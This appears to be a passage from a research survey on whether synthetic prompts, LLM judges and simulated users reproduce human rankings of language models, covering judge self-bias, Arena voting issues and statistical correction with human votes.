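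Newer judges show similar preferences in some tests. In *CSWBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was about equally generous to its own creative writing and to that of related models, compared with human ratings. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds no significant family preference for Llama, Qwen or Sarvam after subtracting human scores for the same answers. Some judges underrate their own answers. In *UDA* (2025), self-bias on Arena-Hard's prompts ranged from −38% to +90%.

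Using related models as generator and judge isn't always harmful, since Qwen judges often matched Arena better on prompts from Qwen generators than on prompts from Claude. A family preference may also be too small to change a ranking. In *Re-Search* (2026), three judges rated models from their own families 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but removing those ratings did not change the order of the models. Removing ratings from related judges also did not change the order of 12 models in *CSWBench*.

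Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so two models can be related even when their names and families differ. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how far judges favour models trained on such text. Its bias score averages 23.6% when the judge itself wrote the training text, 8.9% when a model from the same series wrote it, and 2.8% when the writer belonged to a different series of the same family. A judge from another company could therefore still be biased if one of the models it judges was trained on its answers.

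## Do the results hold for questions about documents and for long conversations?

The results hold less reliably for questions about documents and for long conversations. Generated questions about documents can identify good search settings, but in the closest test, the language model that did best on them was often not the one that did best on human-written questions. For conversations, a language model can play the user. In the most direct comparison, these simulated users produced almost the same ranking as people, but the comparison covered only four models.

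### Search settings and language models

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds passages in a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer the question. A company might use it for a chatbot that answers customers' questions from its product manuals.

A generator can write test questions from the same documents, along with reference answers. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) checked whether such questions rank systems as human-written ones do. The study used four collections of documents, two from Wikipedia and two from the software company Pega. The human-written questions for the Pega collections came from real use of the company's internal chatbots. Each collection had 94 to 100 human-written questions and 100 from GPT-4o. Automatic measures scored the answers to both sets, so the comparison involves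 human questions and reference answers but no human ratings.

The first experiment kept the language model fixed and compared four search settings: returning one passage, up to five, up to ten, or always ten, however poorly they matched the question. Average tau was 0.84 with BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer, and 0.67 with a measure of similarity in meaning. Four settings make six pairs, so a tau of 0.84 means the two rankings disagreed, on average, on about one pair for every two collections.

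This was a fairly easy test, because more passages usually led to better answers and the results from both sets of questions reflected that. Agreement almost disappeared (tau = 0.08) on context precision, which measures whether the search step puts useful passages near the top. The top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, probably because GPT-4o had written each one from a single document, but one passage was often too little for most of the human-written sets. Generated questions would therefore make a search step that returns a single passage look better than it is.

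The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. This time the rankings differed substantially, and tau was low or negative for several combinations of collection and measure.

Five models make only ten pairs, so a single swapped pair changes tau by 0.2. With about 100 questions, models of similar quality can easily swap ranks by chance, and two sets of human-written questions might not have agreed perfectly either. Van Elburg and colleagues did not test for significance because they had so few models. The experiment gives good reason to distrust generated questions for choosing a model, but it can't show how often those questions would lead to the wrong choice.

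Differences in style may explain why the ranking of search settings held but the ranking of models did not. In SQuAD, one of the Wikipedia collections, the human reference answers average four words, whereas GPT-4o's are full sentences. A model's style affects all the search settings in much the same way if it writes every answer, but when different models are compared, a terse one can gain on the human-written set and lose on the generated one.

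Reference answers can't be the only cause, because the models' order also changed on two measures that don't use them. The human and generated questions also differed. One person asked how many state parks Virginia has, and the reference answer gives one number for 1936 and another for 2016. A generated question from the same collection is about which award an actor won at a particular film festival. Self-bias may also have contributed, because GPT-4o was one of the five models being ranked.

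### What people type into a search box

Two studies from 2026 compared generated questions with what users of a particular system ask. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university faculty. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

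| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share answered by the three most requested pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share with no suitable page | 0% | 49% |

A student might type just "Timetable?", while a generated question asks about the administrative conditions for registering for the next semester. Nearly half of the students' questions had no suitable page because they needed personal or live information or were too vague. For these questions, a good chatbot would have to ask for details, refer the student to a person or say that it doesn't know. The generated set doesn't test this, because every question in it comes from a page that contains the answer.

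The next table shows how often the right page was among the five pages each search method returned. It covers all the generated questions and the 165 student questions that had a page. Dense search matches meaning, and hybrid search also matches exact words.

| Search method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, with ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
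| Dense, with Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, with Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |
| Always the five most requested pages | 0.233 | 0.545 | – |

A method that always returns the same five pages, whatever the question, would tie with the best real search method on the students' questions. Choosing those pages requires knowing beforehand which ones students want. But the tie shows that students' questions are concentrated on a few pages, such as the academic calendar. A generated set that covers every page evenly reflects little of this concentration.

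Hybrid search was best on the generated questions but not on the students', where it found the right page 87 times and dense search with Qdrant found it 90 times. Kucia and Gawlik describe the ranking as inverted, but with a difference of three questions, it is safer to conclude that hybrid search's lead disappeared. A team that relied on the generated set would have chosen a method eight times slower than the fastest one, with no visible benefit to students. The students' questions came from a survey, and people may write less in a survey than to a chatbot.

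The second study, *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), took 1,000 real queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia. Only 21.0% were well-formed sentences and 40.4% were in keyword style, such as the Danish for "human anatomy". GPT-5.2 wrote 1,000 questions from the encyclopedia's articles, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each question once as keywords and once as a natural question.

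One of the search methods, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary answer and then looks for passages that resemble it. This often finds more but takes much longer. The researchers compared using HyDE for every query with using a cascade, which starts with ordinary hybrid search and calls a language model only if that finds nothing. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and queries for which the search found nothing counted as 1.

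| Queries | Average words | Well-formed | Cascade's lead over HyDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 7.0 | 21.0% | +0.140 |
| Generated, as first written | 21.5 | 65.3% | −0.048 |
| Generated, rewritten as keywords | 6.5 | 38.1% | −0.139 |
| Generated, rewritten as questions | 14.4 | 97.5% | +0.010 |

The cascade is better on real queries, but HyDE is better on two of the three generated sets. The keyword set is closest to the real queries in length but gives the most misleading result. Its phrases are short but full of descriptive terms, such as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style", whereas real users often just name the topic, which is frequently an article's title. Shortening generated questions is therefore not enough to reproduce the results from real queries.

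The gap is smaller than the study's headline figures suggest. Hussain and Nielbo write that generated queries imply a need for a language model in the search step more than 90% of the time, compared with 27.8% for real queries. The 27.8% is the share for which hybrid search found nothing. By the same measure, the share for the generated sets would be only about 21% to 38%, judging by the number of queries that hybrid search could answer. The reversal in the table is better evidence because every set was scored the same way.

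These reversals are consistent with the earlier study's good results for search settings. Van Elburg and colleagues mostly varied how many passages the search step returned, and returning more tends to help however a question is worded. The two newer studies compared different ways of searching, and searching by exact words or by an imagined answer helps much more with some kinds of wording than with others.

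### Generated exam questions

Generated questions did much better in a test where the models had to answer from memory, without seeing the documents the questions were based on. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) divided documents into sections and had a generator list the topics in each. The generator then wrote a question on each topic, with an answer and an explanation of why that answer was correct.

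The researchers used passages from 12 existing datasets that already had human-written questions, 100 passages from each. Thirteen models took turns as the generator, and the correlations match a ranking of the same number of models. These are some of the rhos between the models' ranking on generated questions and their ranking on human-written ones:

| Generator | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
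| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.923 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.797 | 0.434 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.753 | 0.456 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.253 | 0.418 |
| Five generators combined | 0.907 | 0.610 |

Llama 4 Maverick's multiple-choice questions ranked the models much as the human-written questions did. Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings are the same for multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but most of the correlations in their table are much lower for open-ended questions. Open-ended questions are closer to what people ask a chatbot, and their answers need a judge, which adds another source of error.

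The questions from GPT-4.1 mini were too easy. They were long and gave away so much that every model scored close to 100% on the multiple-choice version. The Pearson correlation between accuracy on these questions and on the human-written ones was only 0.276, compared with 0.823 for Maverick's. The model rankings agreed more closely, with a rho of 0.753, but the ranking from GPT-4.1 mini's questions depended on very small differences in accuracy. A developer can detect this problem without human data by checking whether all the scores are close to 100%.

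The best result looks stronger than it is because of two design choices. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, which made many pairs easy to order. Maverick also rewrote the human-written questions to make sense without their passages, which may have made them more like its own questions. The paper reports that rewriting them with a different model made little difference.

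The team also generated questions from six textbooks to imitate parts of MMLU-Pro. The ranking on the generated version correlated with the ranking on the original (rho = 0.83). The researchers checked 120 generated questions by hand and found that nine had a flaw in the question or its answer.

All the comparisons were with human-written tests, not human preferences. A rho of 0.923 means that a generated exam can replace a human-written exam on the same material fairly well, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the answers of the highest-scoring models. It also doesn't show which model is best at answering from retrieved passages, because a model that knows less may still read a passage just as well.

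### Simulated users

A fixed set of prompts can't fully test a conversation, because what a user writes next depends on the model's last answer. Developers therefore have a language model play the user, writing one message at a time, so each model being tested gets different prompts. The simulated user's habits may then help some models more than others, so the effects of those habits are less likely to cancel out in the ranking than if every model got the same prompts.

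In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones. Their method, realsim, starts from about 1,000 real conversations in 16 subject areas, from job applications to mental health. A language model summarises what each user was trying to do, and a simulated user then attempts the same task with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. The researchers compared real and simulated conversations on eight features, including message length, emotion, errors and the feedback users gave.

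For feedback, they sorted the user's messages into types such as praise, complaints and requests to try again. If a share p of real messages and a share q of simulated ones belong to type k, the difference between the two groups is

$$\frac12\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

This is the smallest share of messages that would have to change type to make the two groups match.

| User | Words per conversation | Difference in feedback |
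|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, generic persona | 418 | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed persona | 2,102 | 27.3% |

Most simulated users wrote far more than real people, praised the assistant more and revealed more about themselves. A persona tailored to the task made GPT-5.2 even wordier. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, was the most realistic on most features, although its vocabulary was much less varied than real people's. Its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the real conversations in the test, so it had an advantage.

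Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to serve and may make chatbots look better than they are. Realsim tested only one assistant, so it can't show whether this would change how models rank.

### How simulated users affect scores

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's score depends on which model plays the customer. It used τ-Bench, a test in which an agent helps a shop's customer return or change orders. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up in the correct state and the customer has received all the requested information. GPT-4o was always the agent, and its success rate on 115 tasks was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. Two equally able agents could therefore score about nine points apart if they were tested with different simulated customers.

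The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With American participants, the success rate was 30.8% on tasks where GPT-4o had failed all five simulated attempts and 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three.

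Part of the first gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that completes a task 14% of the time has almost an even chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the hardest tasks were probably easier than they looked. The choice of tasks is less likely to explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%. The average task in the full test had a success rate of about 68% with the same simulated customer, so a 60% success rate is more likely to reflect bad luck than good luck.

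The agent's success rate was also higher for American participants who spoke Standard American English (50.6%) than for those who spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. If one agent handles dialect better than another, tests with simulated customers who write polished standard English may not reveal the difference. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, so their study doesn't show whether this happens.

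### People and simulated users ranking the same models

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the order holds. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. Each person did this up to four times, discussing a subject of their choice, personal values, a controversial issue or emotional wellbeing, and ranked the models each time.

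All four models were versions of Llama. One was the ordinary model, and one received a description of the user in its instructions. The researchers had trained the other two on people's preferences, one on everyone's combined and one with an adjustment for each individual. People liked the individually adjusted model best, then the one trained on everyone's preferences, then the ordinary model, and liked the one given a description of the user least.

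GPT-4o then played each participant, using the person's background, values and stated wishes for AI. In one version, it read the person's four conversations and ranked the models, which gave the human order except that the top two models were swapped. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models, and the order matched the human one exactly.

The swap is a minor error because people barely distinguished those two models. Their average ratings were 1.46 points apart on a 100-point scale, and the difference in how often people ranked them first was not significant. The exact match is also limited evidence, since a random order of four models would match people's ranking one time in 24.

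The simulators were much worse at predicting individual rankings. The table compares them with how well people's own ratings of the models matched their rankings in the same session:

| Prediction of a person's ranking | Average tau | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
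| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |

A tau of 0.11 means that GPT-4o ordered about 56% of pairs as the person did. It could still get the overall order right because the comparison included 1,855 rankings. With that many, chance moves the share of rankings that put one model above another by only about two percentage points either way, so even a weak tendency in the right direction can be detected. With 100 simulated conversations, the margin would be about ten points, and a developer could easily get a different order.

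Randomizing the order of the models also mattered. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the model listed last only 7.2% of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models in every session, which spread this advantage evenly. With a fixed order, a model's position could have affected its ranking more than its answers did.

The simulated conversations differed from the human ones. People brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news, while GPT-4o tended to raise subjects such as remote work and universal basic income. People's messages averaged 7.28 for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 10, and GPT-4o's averaged 2.27. The models also expressed stronger opinions with simulated users. The order of the models stayed the same, which suggests that much of the effect of simulating users was common to all four.

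It may also have survived because people and simulated users favoured longer answers to about the same degree. The two models trained on preferences wrote the longest answers, and adjusting for length considerably reduced their lead among people. Simulated users might do less well at ranking models whose answers are similar in length.

### The 909 rated conversations

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared more models on longer tasks. They paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. The assistant helped with a mathematics problem in about half of the conversations and helped write a document in the rest. The conversations averaged about seven turns and took more than 20 minutes. People rated the assistant from 1 to 10 at the end.

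GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. When GPT-4o was given basic instructions to reason about the user's next message, the model's ratings correlated with people's ratings with a rho of 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Detailed user profiles raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70. A profile described, for instance, how long the person's messages were, how they gave feedback and which mathematical ideas they found difficult.

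The researchers extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator was meant to imitate. The improvement shows that knowing how users behave helps, but a developer without real conversations would have no such profiles.

The correlations also cover 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, not just the nine assistants. If people give every assistant lower ratings on hard problems, a simulator that does the same will get a positive correlation even if it can't distinguish between the assistants. For documents, people rated the two Phi-3 models lowest and the others about equally, so there was little other order to reproduce. Dou and colleagues then used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, with GPT-5 first on both tasks, but the human ratings did not cover the newer models.

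In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used the same 909 conversations to test simulators that also rate the assistant. They trained versions of Gemma 3 on about 130,000 real conversations from WildChat. Before writing each message, the simulator writes a note on what the user might think of the last answer and scores that answer from 1 to 5. Real users had left no such notes, so Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed them for the training data from what the users wrote next.

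For the test, each simulator read the human conversations and rated every answer. The researchers compared its average rating for a conversation with the person's rating:

| Size of Gemma 3 | Rho, prompted to act as a user | Rho, trained on real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.343 | 0.383 |

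Training helped the two smaller models significantly, but the gain for the largest could be due to chance. All the correlations are modest, partly because people's ratings are inconsistent. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed 78.5% of the time and were more than one point apart 41.9% of the time.

These figures are correlations between ratings of single conversations, and they don't show whether the simulators put the nine assistants in the right order. Write h for a person's rating of a conversation, s for the simulator's, and m for the assistant. The extent to which the two ratings rise and fall together has two parts:

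$$\operatorname{Cov}(h,s)=\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[h\mid m],\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid m]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(h,s\mid m)\big]$$

Only the first part, which compares the assistants' average ratings, concerns their ranking. The second compares good and bad conversations with the same assistant. A simulator that rates bad conversations lower but gives every assistant the same average rating would have a respectable correlation and be useless for ranking. As with judges, a low correlation on single conversations doesn't rule out a correct ranking. Naous and colleagues could check the ranking with their existing data by averaging both sets of ratings for each assistant and comparing the two orders.

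## What human data is needed to check a synthetic prompt set?

A team needs questions from the people who will use the model and those people's votes on the answers. A few hundred votes can be enough to decide between two fairly close models, or to show that the difference is too small to matter, but not to rank a dozen models. To do that, the team has to rely on a public human ranking such as Arena's and accept its voters and rules.

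### Who votes on Arena

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues wrote that they expected most LMArena voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. The site also lists students, developers and everyday users, but gives no figures. The prompts suggest that voters share particular interests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 33,000 published Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

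Arena's crowd also changes. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A prompt set that matched Arena's ranking one year could match it less well two years later, even if the set and the models stayed the same.

### Private tests before release

Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the model developer Cohere, examined records of about two million Arena battles. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. By mid-2025, LMArena counted more than 300 such tests and about 400 public models.

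The chosen version may have the highest score because it was lucky or because Arena's voters prefer it. To measure luck, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margin of error on the difference is about 30 points, so chance could easily explain this 17-point gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Chance is a less likely explanation for that 38-point gap.

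LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that luck adds little to a score. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each raises the score by about 11 points, and that the gain fades as new votes come in. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the much larger gains simulated by Singh and colleagues in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depend on how much the simulated versions differ in strength. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for these gains, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

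LMArena seems right about luck, although 11 points can still be worth several places near the top. It also says that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. The programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply avoided the main issue, that companies could pick the best score and keep the others secret. For anyone checking a prompt set, the main risk is that a company chooses the version that suits Arena's voters. That version's score is then accurate for Arena but may be too high for other users. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the chosen version's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

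Singh and colleagues also warn that the version of a model on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use. If so, a prompt set's ranking could differ from the voters' ranking simply because the voters judged a different model.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Companies whose models appear often on Arena also receive more of its prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data. They trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard:

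| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an automatic judge, so the experiment doesn't show a gain with human voters. That is correct, but it makes the result more relevant to benchmarks, because training on prompts from the same source can raise a model's benchmark score, and nobody has shown that people would like its answers any better.

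The two sides also disagree about how much of Arena's data went to open models, but their totals are close. Singh and colleagues' estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, and LMArena's figure is 40.9%.

They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the votes it won on older prompts. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. It is therefore safer to check a prompt set against models that collected their votes during the same period.

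### Careless, dishonest and evenly split votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how bad votes affect the ranking by replacing some of 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models. With 10% random votes, two of the three models they followed moved by five places. When 10% of votes were cast dishonestly for each of the three in turn, they rose by four, seven and nine places.

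Random votes are a less serious problem than dishonest ones. They narrow every lead without favouring any model, as do the mistakes of a judge that errs equally often in both directions. With 10% random votes, every lead shrinks by a tenth, so a win rate of 60% falls to 59%. About a quarter more votes would make up for the lost information. The moves of five places were probably due to chance in a small dataset, since Llama 2 13B fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%. Dishonest votes all push in one direction, so more of them increase the error. The experiment assumed that Arena filtered out very few bad votes, and its real filters may catch more.

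Honest, careful people also disagree. Zhao, Rush and Goyal had four computer science students rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve education, with clear instructions and unlimited time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement never exceeded 0.28 on any aspect of the answers. A team therefore can't identify careless voters just by their disagreement with the majority. The researchers suggest asking voters for a short reason, which encourages them to think and makes careless votes easier to spot.

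### Why comparisons are safer than ratings

People's standards also rise over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

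The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, so new voters can't fully explain it. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner stayed flat, so people had become harder to please without changing which answer they preferred.

A team that asks people to score model A in March and model B in September could therefore underrate B. Side-by-side comparisons avoid this, because the same person judges both answers at the same time.

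### Two other human rankings

Scale AI and Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, have built rankings that address some of the complaints about Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking from its own chat application. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes Prolific's ranking, HUMAINE.

| | Arena | SEAL Showdown | HUMAINE |
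|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Any visitor | Verified users of Scale's application | 23,404 paid people in the US and UK |
| What they compare | Answers from two unnamed models | The next answer in an ongoing chat, from the current model and a rival | Two whole conversations of at least three turns, with the same user messages |
| Typical requests | About 30% on programming and AI development | 12.4% coding | 71.5% requests for information |
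| Corrections | Style | Length, formatting and loading time | Age, ethnicity and politics, to match the census |

Showdown's voters are not typical of the public either. Their median age is 31, and almost nine in ten have been to college. But heavy users don't dominate the results, as people with fewer than 20 comparisons each account for 95.3% of the total.

Length had a large effect on their votes. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. People also preferred answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that a wait may make an answer seem more carefully considered. Slow models may also be better in ways the formula doesn't measure. If so, correcting for loading time would remove part of a real difference in quality.

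These corrections change the ranking even though the people, questions and votes stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from first to fourth, and Claude Opus 4 rises from sixth to third. Of the 78 pairs among Showdown's 13 models, seven change order, and six of those include Gemini 2.5 Pro. A prompt set that exactly reproduced one version of the ranking would therefore not match the other.

In HUMAINE, which doesn't correct for style, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a 95.6% probability of ranking first. The ranking depends on who votes. A model's position within an age group differs from its overall position by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, was second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

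Chance alone probably doesn't explain the effect of age, since Petrova and colleagues collected similar numbers of comparisons from every group. But participants chose their own topics, and older and younger people may have asked about different things, so some of the effect could come from their questions rather than their taste in answers.

Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for the overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Ordinary chats often don't test a model's ethics. A team that cares about such a quality needs prompts that test it, or most of its human votes will be ties.

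The data have since grown. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) counts 174,000 HUMAINE votes on 33 models.

### Matching one group and missing another

Suppose people under 35 prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, and older people prefer A 42% of the time. A wins overall only if more than about 62% of voters are under 35. In Showdown, 58.2% of voters are under 35, so B would win narrowly. A prompt set that ranked A first would therefore be wrong by Showdown's standard, even though its ranking would be right for a company with mostly young customers.

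Language can have an even larger effect. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) ranked 52 models separately for different groups of Arena voters. The five best models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for individual language families. Grok-4 came last on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of these shifts must be due to chance, because the analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, which is less than one vote per model.

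The paper reports that 72% of the votes with a winner cancel out, meaning that each can be paired with an opposite vote on the same two models. But if everyone had the same 64% chance of preferring A to B, the 36 votes in 100 for B would cancel 36 of those for A, which also makes 72%. Cancelled votes therefore don't show that groups disagree, and the separate rankings are better evidence that they do.

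A team should therefore choose a human ranking before comparing its prompt set with any, picking the one whose voters, language, subjects and treatment of style best fit its own users. If it compares the prompt set with several rankings and reports only the best match, it repeats the selective reporting that Singh and colleagues criticised on Arena.

### Correcting many automatic verdicts with a few human ones

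No public ranking may fit, or it may not include the models a team is considering. The team can then collect a small number of human votes and use them to correct its judge. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, developed a method for this that also shows how uncertain each model's position is. It works as follows:

1. A judge compares pairs of answers to a large number of prompts.
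2. People compare the same pairs of answers for a random sample of those prompts.
3. The difference between the judge and the people on the sample gives a correction for each model.
4. A statistical test shows which models still clearly differ after the correction.
5. Each model gets a set of possible ranks.

For model m, write h for the share of its comparisons that it won with people, j for its share with the judge on the same sample, and J for its share with the judge on all the other prompts. The corrected win rate is

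$$\hat\theta_m=h_m+\lambda\,(J_m-j_m)$$

The formula starts with the human result. The term in brackets shows whether the sample was, by chance, unusually favorable to the model, according to the judge. The weight λ ranges from 0, where the judge's verdicts have no effect, to 1, and is larger when those verdicts track people's more closely.

Suppose a judge makes 6,000 comparisons among three models. Both the judge and people vote on another 300 comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs, and they agree 80% of the time. The best weight is then about 0.6.

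| Model | Judge, 6,000 comparisons | Judge, shared 300 | People, shared 300 | Corrected win rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 62% | 54% | 54.6% | 1–2 |
| B | 50% | 51% | 58% | 57.4% | 1–2 |
| C | 37% | 37% | 38% | 38.0% | 3 |

The judge alone would have ranked A first with high confidence. After the correction, B leads A by 2.8 points. Two models in this example must differ by about 14 points to be distinguished at 95% confidence, so either A or B could be first, but C is clearly last.

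With k models, a model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is k minus the number that are clearly worse. With enough human comparisons, there is at least a 95% chance that every model's true rank lies between its best and worst possible ranks. The gap required to call one model clearly better than another is so wide because the 95% applies to all the models at once.

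The judge adds less than one might expect. If r is the correlation between its verdicts and people's, and automatic verdicts are plentiful, n human comparisons are worth about as much as

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

human comparisons without a judge. If the two sides win about equally often and there are no ties, 80% agreement corresponds to an r of 0.6, so 300 human comparisons are worth about 470. With 65% agreement, they are worth only about 330. No number of automatic verdicts can replace the human sample when the judge is mediocre.

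Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on Arena votes for 12 early chatbots and compared its results with a ranking from 6,336 human votes. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most likely rank differed from the human ranking for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. After a correction based on 990 human votes, three models still had a different rank. The results kept improving as the number of human votes rose from 66 to 2,970, but by less each time.

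The paper's sets of possible ranks look too narrow. They contain no more than about three ranks on average, even though 990 votes provide only 15 for each pair of models. The printed formula for the uncertainty divides by the total number of comparisons, but it should divide by the number of comparisons each model took part in. With 12 models and evenly spread comparisons, this error would make the margins six times too small. The example above uses the corrected, wider margins. A team can check its own margins by resampling its prompts at random many times and measuring how much the results vary.

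### What the guarantee assumes about the prompts

The guarantee holds only if the human sample and the remaining prompts are drawn at random from the same source. If a model wrote all the prompts, the method corrects the judge's errors and estimates which model people prefer on generated prompts. It doesn't show whether the same people would prefer another model on their own questions.

Mixing real and generated questions doesn't solve this. If people vote on real questions while the judge's other verdicts are on generated ones, J and j no longer have the same average. The estimate is then wrong by λ times the difference, and more votes won't fix that. To learn about real questions, the team needs to give real questions to both the judge and the voters.

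Real questions are useful even before anyone votes. Write J for the judge's average verdict in favour of A, and U for the users'. The total error of a synthetic test has two parts:

$$J_{\text{generated}}-U_{\text{real}}=\left(J_{\text{generated}}-J_{\text{real}}\right)+\left(J_{\text{real}}-U_{\text{real}}\right)$$

The team can measure the first bracketed part by running its judge on both kinds of prompts. It needs human votes only for the other part.

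### Giving the useful prompts more weight

Human preferences could also show which prompts deserve more weight. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried this with results from more than 4,000 models on five existing benchmarks. If x is the list of a model's scores on the individual questions, its new total is w·x, with one weight in w for each question. A program chooses the weights by minimizing

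$$\sum_{i\text{ preferred to }j}\log\left(1+e^{-(w\cdot x_i-w\cdot x_j)}\right)$$

Each term is large when the weighted test puts the less preferred model ahead. The researchers then checked whether the weights also ranked models that the program hadn't seen. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, this was the pairwise accuracy:

| Target preference | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
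|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 54.2% | 67.5% | 77.8% |
| Helpfulness, GPT2 | 48.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% |
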